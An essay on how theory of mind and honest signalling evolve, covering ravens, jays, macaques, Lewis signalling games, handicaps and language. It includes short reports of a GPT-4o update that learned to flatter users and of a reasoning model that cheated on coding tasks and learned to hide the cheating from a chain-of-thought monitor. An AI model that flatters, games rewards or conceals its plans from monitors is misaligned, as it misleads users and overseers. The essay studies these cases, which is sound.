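Ravens and jays hide food and steal from each other's stores, so it matters to them who is watching. Bugnyar and colleagues tested whether ravens understand that they might be watched even when no other bird is in sight. They taught ravens to look through a peephole into the next room, where a person was hiding cheese. Later, each raven hid its own food while a loudspeaker in the empty room next door played the sounds of another raven.

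The ravens finished hiding their food sooner when the peephole was open than when it was closed, and they went back less often to improve the hiding place. They behaved in much the same way when another raven could see them through a window. With the peephole, they couldn't have been reacting to another bird's gaze because no other bird was there, and they had never hidden food near an open peephole before. As in the goggles test, each raven had to apply its own experience, in this case of looking through the hole.

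Only nine ravens completed the experiment, and as a group they showed no significant preference for hiding food in the part of the room that couldn't be seen through the peephole, as a good understanding of seeing would suggest they should. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment to support the view that ravens appear to understand that others have beliefs. This goes further than the evidence, because the experiment tested only whether ravens understand what others can see.

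In a 2001 experiment, seven scrub-jays that had stolen from other birds hid worms, either in private or while another jay watched, and recovered them alone three hours later. If another jay had watched, they often hid the worms again in new places. When the same birds used two trays, one watched and one private, they re-hid 45% of the worms they recovered from the watched tray and 4% of those from the private one. Jays that had seen others hide food but had never stolen any re-hid hardly any worms. The jays that had stolen seem to have expected other jays to steal as well.

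According to *After 150 years of watching*, the psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argued for a simpler explanation, that the jays had learned to re-hide food after being watched. This explanation has to account for the birds without experience of theft, which had also hidden food in front of others. *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’* set out another, a computer model in which a dominant onlooker causes stress and stress makes a bird hide more food. *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* tested that idea by letting the jays discover real thefts, and rejected it. The ravens' behaviour also counts against the stress explanation, since stress should have made them return to their stores more often when they thought another bird could see them.

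The most serious problem for the bird evidence is replication. In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* (2021), Amodio, Farrar and colleagues reported five experiments on a related species, including repeats of earlier work. Nicola Clayton, one of the team, had helped produce the earlier positive results. The jays showed little sign of considering what an onlooker could see or which food it wanted. If they had considered what it wanted, they should have preferred a hidden tray in the first experiment when the onlooker was hungry for their food, but the trend was in the opposite direction. That experiment used only seven birds and could easily have missed a real effect, though the original experiments were just as small and could easily have produced false positives.

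If the raven and scrub-jay results hold up, *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) suggests that something like an understanding of seeing probably evolved separately in birds and in primates. Their last common ancestor, which lived more than 300 million years ago, already had a vertebrate brain and eyes, so Lineweaver's objection about a shared toolkit still applies. False-belief understanding has much less support as a convergent trait, since nobody has good evidence of it outside primates.

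### Macaques in two kinds of society

If social life produced these abilities, comparing species with different social lives could help show which part of it mattered. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (Schwob, Bettle and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 rhesus macaques with 40 Barbary macaques. The species are closely related and live in groups of similar size, but rhesus macaques have a steep hierarchy with severe aggression, while Barbary macaques are more tolerant and form more alliances. Rhesus macaques should be better at reading others if competition mattered, and Barbary macaques should be better if cooperation did.

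In one task, a monkey watched a woman see a piece of fruit move into a box. She then reached either into that box or into an empty one. The monkeys looked for an average of 4.0 seconds when she reached into the empty box and 2.9 seconds when she reached into the one with the fruit, as if her mistake had surprised them. The species did not differ on this task. They also responded similarly to one another when a person looked up at nothing, and when a person who had reached for one object switched to another, though the evidence that monkeys noticed the switch was weak.

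Of the Barbary macaques, 35% passed all three tasks, compared with 12% of the rhesus macaques. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a monkey passed a task if its response went even slightly in the right direction, so about 12% would pass all three by chance. The main finding, that very different social styles can go with similar social skills, seems sound. Schwob and colleagues suggest that a rhesus macaque might use its knowledge of what others want to get it before they do, while a Barbary macaque might use it to find out who wants grooming. Both species live in large groups, so comparing them can't show whether a solitary animal would have developed the same skills.

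The researchers did not test false beliefs because they knew of no evidence that macaques understand them. Sauciuc and Persson cite one result that suggests they do, in which Japanese macaques looked where an actor with a false belief would be expected to act. Earlier looking tests had found no such evidence in other monkeys.

### Why predicting text could reward the same inference

Tracking beliefs can help a language model, even though it has no food to protect, because the words it learns to predict depend on what their writers know and want, and on what the characters in a story believe. The loss for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. Suppose Sally leaves a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is away, and the next word in the story, which tells where she looks for it when she returns, is "basket". A model that gives "basket" and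 "box" a probability of 0.5 each receives a loss of 0.69. One that tracks Sally's belief might give "basket" 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. One that tracks only the marble's location might give it 0.05, for a loss of 3.0.

Gradient descent therefore favours weights that distinguish the characters' beliefs from the facts, but the pressure is weak. If one word in a thousand depends on a false belief, raising the probability assigned to the correct word from 0.5 to 0.95 in those cases reduces the average loss by only 0.0006 nats per word. Learning more common patterns, such as grammar, reduces the loss much more, which may be why early models did poorly on false-belief stories.

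The loss also rewards any shortcut that predicts the right word. In most false-belief stories the character looks in the first place mentioned, so a model could score well by learning only that pattern. This is the language-model version of the behaviour rule, and it is a bigger worry for models than for apes because the training text includes many copies of the Sally-Anne story and psychologists' explanations of the answer.

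### Tests of language models

The psychologist Michal Kosinski started the current argument in early 2023, when he reported that recent models could solve false-belief tasks and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. Tomer Ullman replied within weeks by changing the stories slightly. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed it contained chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read the label.

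The version Kosinski published in 2024 was much stricter. Each of its 40 tasks consisted of eight stories, including ones in which the character knew the truth, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. A model that always named the first location or always trusted the label would therefore have solved none. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, while the best earlier models solved 20%.

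In the same year, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing it. Its answers usually identified the remark as hurtful but left open whether the speaker had known. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker had known or hadn't, GPT-4 answered correctly. Llama 2, a weaker model from Meta, seemed to beat people on this test, but further checks suggested that its score came from a bias towards answering that the speaker didn't know.

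Other tests from late 2024 found larger gaps. Melanie Sclar and colleagues wrote a program that searched for stories models would get wrong, and GPT-4o's accuracy on them fell as low as 9%. Yuling Gu and colleagues told models about a shopper who picks up a tin of crisps without knowing it has gone mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always answered that she didn't know about the mould, but in stories like this it correctly predicted what the person would do next, such as pay for the crisps, only about half the time. Both results come from a model that is now old, and a search for the hardest stories would probably find some that people get wrong too. Gu's result is more informative because it separates knowing what someone believes from using that knowledge to predict what they will do.

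In a 2025 review, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman argued that much of the disagreement comes from mixing up two questions. Some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them by a similar computation. The review also warned that tests often measure other abilities as well. A model that fails the transparent-bag story may understand beliefs but not realize that people can see through clear plastic. Apes may also fail food-choice tests for reasons unrelated to theory of mind.

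### Belief representations inside a model

Researchers can address the question about computation more directly in a model than in an ape, because they can read and change every number inside it. In 2024, Wentao Zhu and colleagues found that they could tell from a model's internal activity whether a belief was true or false from a character's point of view. Changing this activity changed the model's answers.

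In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced the steps by which a Llama model with 70 billion weights answers such questions. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model internally tags each character, container and drink, and stores the tags together. When someone asks what Carla thinks is in the cup, the model uses her tag and the cup's to find the right drink. If the story mentions that Bob could see Carla, the model creates another tag for this and uses it to include her actions in Bob's beliefs. The researchers checked each step by copying internal values from the model's run on one story into its run on another and confirming that the answer changed as expected.

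This is good evidence that the model doesn't just repeat familiar endings. It doesn't fully settle whether the model represents beliefs, because a record of what each character has seen would produce the same answers in stories this simple. The last two rows of the table are hard to tell apart even with full access to the mechanism. A system that keeps a separate, updatable record for each character and uses it to predict what that character will do has most of what makes theory of mind useful.

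Language models may still have picked up theory of mind from human text, but an older experiment avoids this problem because its network read no text. In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind used gradient descent to train a network to predict the movements of simple artificial agents in a grid. Some of the agents could see only a short distance, and the researchers sometimes moved an agent's target while the agent could not see it. The network learned to predict that such an agent would head for the target's old location. The setting was tiny, and the network may have learned only a rule about lines of sight. Still, the result suggests that learning to predict agents with limited vision is enough to produce at least the beginnings of theory of mind.

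### Ability without motive

DeepMind's network did not interact with the agents it predicted and could not benefit from them. The ability to predict minds therefore does not itself provide a motive to use it.

Animals seem to use similar abilities for very different purposes. Ravens use their understanding of what others can see to protect their food. Chimpanzees are more likely to give an alarm call if others nearby don't know about the danger. Townrow and Krupenye (2025) found in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* that bonobos pointed out hidden food more often to a person who hadn't seen where it was. The bonobos got to eat the food once the person found it, so they had a selfish reason to help.

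Humans also want to be well thought of. One influential theory traces this motive to ancestors who had to find food together or starve. Anyone seen as a poor partner would have gone hungry, so on this account selection favoured people who monitored how they appeared to others. In a 2012 study by Jan Engelmann and colleagues, five-year-olds stole less when another child was watching, whereas chimpanzees behaved the same whether or not a group-mate could see them. Chimpanzees can track what others see, so they probably lacked the motive more than the ability. In a critical review of the theory, Sauciuc and Persson say they think it exaggerates the divide between apes and humans, and point out that chimpanzees also help others without a reward.

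Representing concern for reputation helps a model predict text, because writers and their characters often have that concern, but text prediction gives the model no reputation of its own to protect. A model can explain exactly why a politician is embarrassed without any tendency to avoid embarrassment itself. Later training can change this. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had weakened the rewards that had limited flattery.

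Seeking approval in this way resembles concern for reputation, and it arose without reproduction. But a reputation lasts from one encounter to the next, and a partner who remembers being flattered or misled can go elsewhere. A thumbs-up rewards a single answer, so it favours pleasing the user now even if the user would later regret trusting the model. To produce something closer to human concern for reputation, engineers would probably have to train models with partners who remember them and can choose whom to work with.

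## Why signals evolve and what keeps them honest

A signal is an act or structure that affects a receiver's behaviour and exists because of that effect, such as a monkey's alarm call or the colour of a flower. Communication doesn't require theory of mind or any prior agreement about what signals mean. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis introduced a game to explain how arbitrary signals could have meaning by convention. Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection can produce such a convention among creatures that understand nothing about it.

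### A code that nobody agreed on

In the simplest version of Lewis's game, the world is in one of two states, and only the sender knows which. The sender gives one of two signals. The receiver observes the signal and chooses one of two acts, one right for each state. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the act is right and 0 if it is wrong. For instance, a monkey that has seen a leopard or an eagle might give one of two calls, and its neighbour then has to climb a tree to escape a leopard or hide in a bush to escape an eagle.

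Two codes work perfectly: A for leopards and B for eagles, or the reverse. Neither is better than the other, so it isn't obvious how a population could settle on one. Skyrms used the replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection in which a type spreads if its payoff is above the population's average and declines if it is below. Suppose leopards and eagles are equally common. Let p be the share of senders who use A for leopards, and q the share of receivers who climb when they hear A, while everyone else follows the reverse code. A sender who uses A for leopards succeeds with probability q, and the other senders succeed with probability 1 − q. This gives

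rate of change of p = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

rate of change of q = q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

If p and q are both exactly one half, nothing changes. If chance raises both to 0.51, senders who use A for leopards do slightly better than the others and spread. Climbing on hearing A is then more likely to be the right response, so receivers who do it spread too, and this helps those senders further. Eventually everyone uses the same code. If chance had lowered both values slightly instead, everyone would have ended up with the opposite code. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) attributes to Skyrms the view that meaning comes from this breaking of the symmetry between the two codes.

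The full game also includes senders who always give the same call and receivers who ignore the calls. Even so, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014) report in *Some dynamics of signaling games* that almost every starting population evolves a perfect code if the two states are equally likely.

### Poor and partial codes

Suppose instead that leopards make 90% of the attacks. A monkey that ignores the calls and always climbs is right 90% of the time. One that follows a code is right only as often as senders use that code, so listening is better only when more than 90% of senders use the same code. When the predators were equally common, any majority was enough. Some populations therefore end up with receivers who always climb, and selection then no longer favours any particular call. A greater imbalance between the predators makes this outcome more likely but less harmful, since always climbing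 fails in only one attack out of ten here.

Mutation can help such a population develop a code. In *Signals*, Skyrms describes a version of the model in which a small fraction of offspring are of a random type. If receivers mutate at least as often as senders, almost every population with two states still reaches a perfect code. If receivers mutate much less often, a population that ignores signals can keep ignoring them. This makes sense because a few mutant listeners are enough to give consistent callers an advantage, while mutant senders only make the calls less reliable.

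A third state creates a different trap, even if all the states are equally likely. Suppose monkeys give call A for both leopards and eagles, and either B or C for snakes. On hearing A, half the listeners climb, which is right for leopards, and half hide, which is right for eagles. All of them check the ground on hearing B or C. They respond correctly two-thirds of the time. A mutant that gives call C for eagles makes its neighbours look for snakes, and a mutant that hides on hearing C hides when the danger is a snake. A better code would need both changes at once. *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* (Pawlowitsch, 2008) shows that selection can trap populations in codes like this, with two signals for one event or one signal for two.

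Populations of limited size can escape a partial code, because genetic drift might leave all the monkeys using only B for snakes, which would free C for eagles. Fox, Touri and Shamma (2013) modelled a finite population in *Dynamics in atomic signaling games*, where members mostly imitate the fittest and occasionally mutate. If mutations are rare enough, the population uses efficient codes nearly all the time in the long run. But getting there could take a very long time, so many codes on any given planet may still be partial.

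### Why receivers stop listening

In Lewis's game, the sender never gains by misleading the receiver, but real animals often do. Suppose two animals compete for food, and 30% of animals are strong. An animal that fights a weak rival gains 2, one that fights a strong rival loses 3, and one that retreats gets nothing. An animal that can't tell whether its rival is strong gains 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 on average by fighting, so it fights.

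Now suppose strong animals growl and weak ones don't. A rival that hears a growl does better to retreat, but this means a weak animal that growls also gets the food. If growling takes no effort and carries no risk, all the weak animals will come to growl. The growl will no longer distinguish strong animals from weak ones, and rivals will do better to fight as before.

Receivers can benefit from heeding a signal even when it is often false. In this example, retreating from a growl is better than fighting whenever more than 40% of growls come from strong animals, so up to about 64% of weak animals could bluff before retreating stopped being the better response. By then most growls would be false. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) uses this reasoning to claim that signals can persist without being honest even on average.

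Economists use the term "cheap talk" for signals that cost nothing and that nobody can verify. How much information they can carry depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) uses a small version of their game. The state θ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the receiver chooses a number r. The payoffs are

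receiver: −(r − θ)²

sender: −(r − θ − γ)²

The receiver does best when r matches the state, and the sender does best when r is γ higher than the state. Suppose the true state is 0 and the receiver believes the signal. If γ is 0.2, the sender gets −0.04 for telling the truth and −0.64 for claiming the state is 1, so honesty is better for the sender. If γ is 0.6, it gets −0.36 for the truth and −0.16 for the lie, so lying is better. Full honesty is stable as long as γ is below 0.5. Up to 0.75, a less precise code can be stable, in which the sender distinguishes 0 from the other two states but doesn't distinguish 1 from 2. At every value of γ, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender always gives the same signal and the receiver always chooses 1. This equilibrium exists even when γ is zero, so shared interests make honest communication possible but don't guarantee it.

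Some information can get through even if no honest equilibrium exists. Huttegger and colleagues give an example with free signals in which the sender always wants the same act, but the receiver wants it only 40% of the time. The sender's average payoff is 0.48 when receivers ignore it, 0.88 when it is honest and they believe it, and 1 when it lies and they believe it. In a small population with rare mutations, everyone signals honestly 57% of the time. Both sides gain a lot when ignored signals give way to honest ones, while lying adds only another 0.12 for the sender, so mutations towards honesty take over more easily than mutations towards lying. The effect weakens as the population grows.

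### What makes lying unprofitable

Overlapping interests are the simplest safeguard against dishonest signals. A nestling that begs for more food than it needs takes it from siblings that share many of its genes, so by Hamilton's rule it gains less by exaggerating. *Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, uses this case to show that partial common interest also lets nestlings beg less intensely and still be honest.

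Repeated encounters can help keep signals honest between unrelated partners. Suppose a believed lie is worth 2 to the signaller and a believed honest signal is worth 1, and nobody believes a liar again. If the chance of another meeting after each encounter is d, lifelong honesty is worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d), which is more than the 2 gained by lying if d is above one half. This kind of honesty, like food-sharing among vampire bats, depends on animals recognising and remembering cheats.

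Some signals seem impossible to fake. A spider shakes its web to show a rival how heavy it is, and a lighter spider can't shake it as hard. A red deer's roar also seems to show size, since bigger stags have longer necks and roar at a lower pitch, but Chisausky and colleagues point out that a stag could in principle grow a longer neck without becoming a better fighter. They suspect that most supposedly unfakeable signals could be faked, but that faking them would do the animal far more harm than good.

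The best-known explanation for why signals stay honest is that they are burdensome to produce. Michael Spence used this idea in economics in 1973 to explain why employers value education. A degree that takes less effort for able people can identify them even if it teaches them nothing useful. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's train is reliable because it is a burden, and in 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to prove him right.

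Going back to the two animals and their food, suppose that being believed is still worth 2, but that growling now has a cost:

| Cost to the strong | Cost to the weak | Net gain for the strong | Net gain for the weak | Who signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | Only the strong |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 | Only the strong |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Everyone |

In the first row, only strong animals signal, as Zahavi and Grafen would expect. In the second, strong animals signal at no loss to themselves, and the signal is just as honest because weak animals would still lose by copying it. In the third, all the animals signal at a loss, and the signal is useless. A loss to honest animals is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. A signal is honest when a cheat would lose more than it gained.

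Signals can stay honest even when signaling lowers every animal's fitness equally, as long as some animals benefit more than others. If begging lowers every chick's fitness by 1, and a meal raises a hungry chick's fitness by 2 and a full one's by 0.5, only the hungry chicks will beg.

### The dispute over handicaps

The second row of the table is the main point of *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019), a long critique of Zahavi's idea that signals evolve because they are wasteful, and that this explains honesty in every kind of communication, even between the cells of a body. In Zahavi's first version, a male with a long tail must be of good quality to have survived with it. Richard Dawkins objected that by this logic selection should favour males with one leg and one eye, and several early models failed to make the idea work.

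Grafen's model changed many minds, including Dawkins's, and the biologist John Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi for having doubted him. In Grafen's main example, a male's chance of survival is qᵃ, where q is his quality and a is how much he advertises. One more unit of advertising multiplies survival by 0.9 for a male with a quality of 0.9, but by 0.5 for a male with a quality of 0.5. For that unit to be worthwhile, it must increase the first male's mating success by 11% and the second male's by 100%. Better males advertise more because the same increase in advertising reduces their survival by a smaller proportion. Penn and Számadó argue that this supports a different idea, which Zahavi published in 1977, that males adjust their displays to what they can sustain, so selection minimises waste. They also say that advertising lowers honest males' survival in Grafen's model only because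 of an extra assumption, which honest signalling doesn't require.

Chisausky and colleagues accept much of this. They reject the handicap principle, that all honest signals must be costly, but defend the handicap hypothesis, that honest signalling is costly in some species. Whether it is costly depends on the shape of the cost curve. Suppose receivers reward a signal of strength x with a benefit of x, and the signal has a cost of x²/(2q) for an animal of quality q. The best choice is x = q, so signals are honest, and the cost is half the benefit. Now suppose that signalling costs nothing up to x = q, and that each further unit costs 2. The best choice is still x = q, but no animal bears a cost. Since nature could contain both kinds of curve, only fieldwork can show which is more common.

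Paper wasps probably have a signal that places no burden on honest signalers. Broken-up spots on a wasp's face indicate that it is a good fighter, and the markings seem to take very few resources to produce. Wasps whose faces exaggerate their fighting ability are attacked more by other wasps, but these extra attacks don't occur if every wasp signals honestly.

Számadó and colleagues want to drop the word "handicap" and explain honesty by trade-offs, in which an animal can't gain more of one thing without giving up some of another. They cite an experiment with people in which signals stayed honest whether they were costly, free or immediately profitable, as long as high-quality signallers faced a better trade-off than low-quality ones.

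The two sides now agree on most of the mathematics. The defenders' hypothesis is sound, but it is much weaker than Zahavi's, and giving it the same name makes his claim look better supported than it is. The critics are also right about the usual evidence. Most researchers measured what honest animals lose by signalling, but they needed to measure what a cheat would have lost. That loss is hard to measure because successful signalling systems contain few cheats.

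### Signals that are partly honest

Signalling can also settle into a state between honesty and silence, which biologists long neglected. Suppose growling carries no penalty for strong animals and a penalty of 1 for weak ones, which is too small to deter them if everyone believes a growl. If hearers retreat from only half of growls, a weak animal that growls gains 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so it does equally well by growling or keeping quiet. If about 64% of the weak growl, hearers also do equally well by fighting or retreating, so neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. Growls are then false 60% of the time, but they still carry some information because every silent animal is weak.

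Game theorists call this a hybrid equilibrium. Huttegger and colleagues report that it is stable in models of job markets and begging chicks, and remains so if mutation is rare. They also note that the signal costs researchers measure in nature are generally too low to support full honesty, which fits hybrid equilibria better. Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated the begging game in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* and found that populations were far more likely to evolve partly honest signals than costly, fully honest ones.

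Outright deception is common too. A male cuttlefish can show a courtship pattern to a female on one side of his body and a female's pattern to a rival male on the other, so that the rival leaves him alone. Some harmless butterflies mimic the wing patterns of poisonous ones.

### What is universal about communication

Communication is a fairly safe prediction for any planet with complex life. Lewis's signalling game requires only that one individual has information another can use, that both gain when it is used well, and that successful behaviour becomes more common. The cells of a body meet these conditions, as do flowers and bees, so the prediction implies nothing about minds.

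A prediction that alien signals are mostly honest would be much less secure, because it depends on how often interests overlap, how often the same individuals meet and how much a signaller loses by lying, all of which vary between species on Earth. The models also give little reason to expect full honesty where interests conflict.

The best-supported universal is that lasting honesty between parties with conflicting interests needs an explanation. If lying benefits senders, they will come to lie, and if listening doesn't benefit receivers, they will come to ignore the senders. This follows from how signaling affects each party, so it should apply to anything that adapts to such effects, whether by natural selection, learning or deliberate choice. We can't predict from this which remedy a species will have. Aliens might punish liars as wasps do, or remember them, or share so many interests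 that the problem seldom arises.

### Learners with one reward, and with two

Two learners can develop a code without reproducing or being related, if the same reward goes to both. In a model that Huttegger and colleagues describe, the sender has an urn for each of two states, and each urn starts with one ball for signal A and one for signal B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each state. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and gives the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and guesses the state marked on it. Both return their balls to the urns they came from, and if the guess was correct, each adds another ball of the same kind.

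If the sender sees state 1 in the first round and sends A, and the receiver guesses correctly, their chance of success the next time state 1 occurs rises from 50% to 61%. Their chance of success in state 2 falls slightly at first, because the receiver is now more likely to guess 1 when it sees A, but later successes with B correct this. When the two states are equally likely, the learners reach a perfect code with probability one. With more states, they can get stuck with an imperfect code, as evolving populations can. Barrett (2006) found in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* that this happens more often when some states are more common than others.

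An engineer can give two learners the same interests by giving them the same score. The sender then has no reason to mislead its partner, because it would lose its own reward. Animals need kinship or some other overlap of interests for even partial alignment. The ease with which communication evolves in trained systems is therefore little evidence of how easily it evolves between rivals.

In 2018, Kris Cao and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to negotiate over how to divide a set of items, and let them exchange symbols with no fixed meaning. The networks learned to communicate with the symbols when they were rewarded for the joint result, but failed to use them effectively when each was rewarded only for its own share. In 2021, Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues showed that networks with partly competing interests can also learn to communicate, but that they communicate less as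 their interests diverge, much as Crawford and Sobel's game predicts.

Something similar can happen between a language model and the people who monitor it. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that wrote out its reasoning before acting and sometimes cheated on programming tasks. It often stated its plan to cheat in that reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed such plans, the model cheated less at first, but with enough training it learned to cheat without mentioning it. The reasoning had been informative while no reward depended on how a monitor reacted to it. The penalty made training favour concealment, because a model that hid its plan avoided the penalty and still earned the reward for cheating.

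## Whether complex communication must become language

A monkey with one call for leopards and another for eagles has a code, but not a language by Kershenbaum's definition, because it can't express anything new. He and several linguists argue that any species able to build technology would have a language. One argument is based on what technology requires, another on the mathematics of computation, and another on how a code changes as new learners keep acquiring it.

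### What a spaceship requires

Kershenbaum argues that the builders of a spaceship must share many ideas, and he told Quanta Magazine that a communication system flexible enough for this "will probably be infinitely flexible". According to Durkin (2022), the linguist Ian Roberts also thinks a technological civilisation without language is highly unlikely, although he describes language broadly, as a means to generate, store and communicate information.

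The step from very many messages to infinitely many is the weak one. Suppose every message has ten positions, with 100 possible words for each. That gives 10²⁰ messages, more than any species could use, but still a finite number. An unlimited number requires recursion, a rule that can apply to its own output. English speakers can turn "the valve leaks" into "Ann knows that the valve leaks", then into "Bob thinks that Ann knows that the valve leaks", and so on. It isn't obvious that spaceships need this. What builders do need is a way to describe parts and faults that nobody has described before, which a fixed list of signals can't provide. (Termites build elaborate mounds without one, but they build much the same mound every generation.)

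In Scientific American's *How Might Aliens Communicate?*, the linguist Elin McCready objects to the assumption that aliens would use language for the same things as people. Humans also use it to joke, lie and perform rituals. Her objection is a reasonable warning to anyone hoping to decode an alien message, but it does little to weaken Kershenbaum's argument, which requires only that the builders exchange information about what they are building.

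### Grammar from minimal computation

The linguist Noam Chomsky used to expect alien languages to be very different from ours. He argued that children inherit a "universal grammar", a set of principles that all human languages follow. For example, in "John believes he is intelligent", "he" can mean John, but in "John believes him to be intelligent", "him" can't. English speakers know this although nobody teaches them. In an interview with Gliedman (1983), *Things No Amount of Learning Can Teach*, Chomsky said that if a Martian language broke these principles, people could not learn it the way children learn English. They would have to study it slowly, over generations, as scientists study physics. According to Universe Today's *Language in the Cosmos I*, he saw nothing special about human grammar at the time, so he assumed that evolution elsewhere would produce a different one.

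Chomsky has since changed his mind. In *Rethinking universality*, Watumull and Chomsky (2020) argue that any language anywhere would resemble human language. They reduce the core of grammar to one operation, Merge, which takes two objects X and Y and forms the set {X, Y} without changing either. Merging "the" and "valve" gives {the, valve}, and merging "close" with the result gives {close, {the, valve}}. Because Merge can apply to its own output, there is no longest sentence.

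Watumull and Chomsky base their expectation that aliens would have Merge on an experiment by Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, and his student Daniel Bobrow. Minsky and Bobrow ran thousands of the simplest Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a short list of rules. Many stopped at once, erased their input or looped forever. All the others counted in effectively the same way. Minsky concluded that any search that starts with simple processes will find arithmetic long before a more complicated alternative. Watumull and Chomsky think that counting reduces to a form of Merge and that evolution would find Merge in the same way. In a 2018 talk with Roberts, quoted in Mental Floss' *Linguists Say We Might Be Able to Communicate With Aliens*, they called this "the overwhelming likelihood".

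This argument hardly depends on natural selection. Watumull and Chomsky suppose that Merge appeared through a simple rewiring of the brain, "with no selectional or other pressures operating", much as a snowflake forms. They therefore expect Merge in artificial intelligence too.

The argument that evolution tends to find Merge because it is so simple has two problems. Evolution modifies existing brains rather than trying programs in order of length, so a rule that is short to write down may be hard to reach. More seriously, Chomsky believes that only humans have Merge. If evolution tends to find it, it is odd that hundreds of millions of years of animal brains produced it only once.

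Jeffrey Punske and Bridget Samuels, who spoke at the same 2018 symposium, made the more cautious prediction that alien languages would have separate meaningful units that combine into larger ones. They pointed out that some linguists doubt whether even nouns and verbs are found in all human languages, and that people may say words one after another partly because of how the human voice works.

### How learners reshape a code

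Punske and Samuels' prediction is close to what linguists call compositionality, where the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Here are three possible codes for four objects:

| Object | One word | Unrelated words | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | ba | ba | ka-po |
| Red square | ba | tigu | ka-le |
| Blue circle | ba | nof | mu-po |
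| Blue square | ba | sheri | mu-le |

A learner who has heard the first three compositional names can work out the fourth, but nobody could guess "sheri". The advantage grows with the number of objects. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes make 1,000 different objects, which can be named with either 1,000 unrelated words or combinations of only 30 parts.

In 2015 Simon Kirby and colleagues explained compositionality as the result of two pressures on a language, to be easy to learn and to distinguish meanings. A code with one word for everything is the easiest to learn but useless for telling objects apart, while a code with an unrelated word for each object distinguishes them all but is hard to learn. A compositional code is fairly easy to learn and still distinguishes objects well.

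Suppose each new learner hears a random half of the 1,000 names and has to make up the rest. An unrelated word has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving one round of learning, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving ten. But "ka" occurs in 100 compositional names, so a learner hears it about 50 times and can easily pass it on. Structure that appears by accident therefore tends to outlast the words around it. In their review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, Galke and Raviv (2024) report that this happens in experiments where people learn an invented language from the previous participant's answers. They add that compositional languages also develop when people have to communicate about a growing number of things.

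This seems the best of the three arguments because it proposes a testable mechanism. It also fits well with Kershenbaum's argument, since even a learner with a perfect memory cannot have heard the name of something not yet invented.

### Combinations in animal calls

If these pressures are common, some animals might combine calls too. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos combine calls compositionally. According to the critique *Structure without semantics*, their data consist of 735 observations of calls, including 170 combinations. A combination was two single calls within two seconds of each other. For each observation, the team recorded which of 336 features were present, such as what the caller was doing.

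*Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* uses chimpanzees to explain how researchers analyze such data. They calculate how often each feature accompanies each call or combination of calls, and use these frequencies to give it a position in a space of circumstances. They then measure how far each combination is from each single call. Chimpanzees' combination of a "ho" and a grunt is closer to those two calls than to any other, so researchers infer that its meaning comes from both.

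*Structure without semantics* concludes that the bonobo data contain no evidence of compositionality. One reason for caution is that 336 features are a lot for 170 combinations. Another is that an animal might be making two separate calls. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* describes this alternative for the Japanese great tit, which gives an alert call followed by a call that summons others. Its neighbours then mob a predator. A listener that hears both calls from one bird can infer that there is danger and that help is wanted, without any rule for combining them. A bonobo could likewise give two different calls because each suits the situation.

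*Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization* calls compositionality trivial when the two pieces of information could just as well come from different sources, and non-trivial when they are structured in a single sequence. Southern pied babblers may do slightly more than add the meanings of two calls together. They often ignore alert calls and approach recruitment calls slowly, but they approach faster and more attentively when they hear the two together, according to *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*. However, a bird that infers danger from one call and a request for help from the other would also have good reason to hurry. The same paper has better evidence from Kanzi, a bonobo raised by humans, who understood word order well enough to tell "put oil in tomato" from "put tomato in oil", though he seems to have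 struggled with phrases inside phrases. But Kanzi learned this from people, so it doesn't show that bonobos do anything similar in the wild.

### Patterns in whale song

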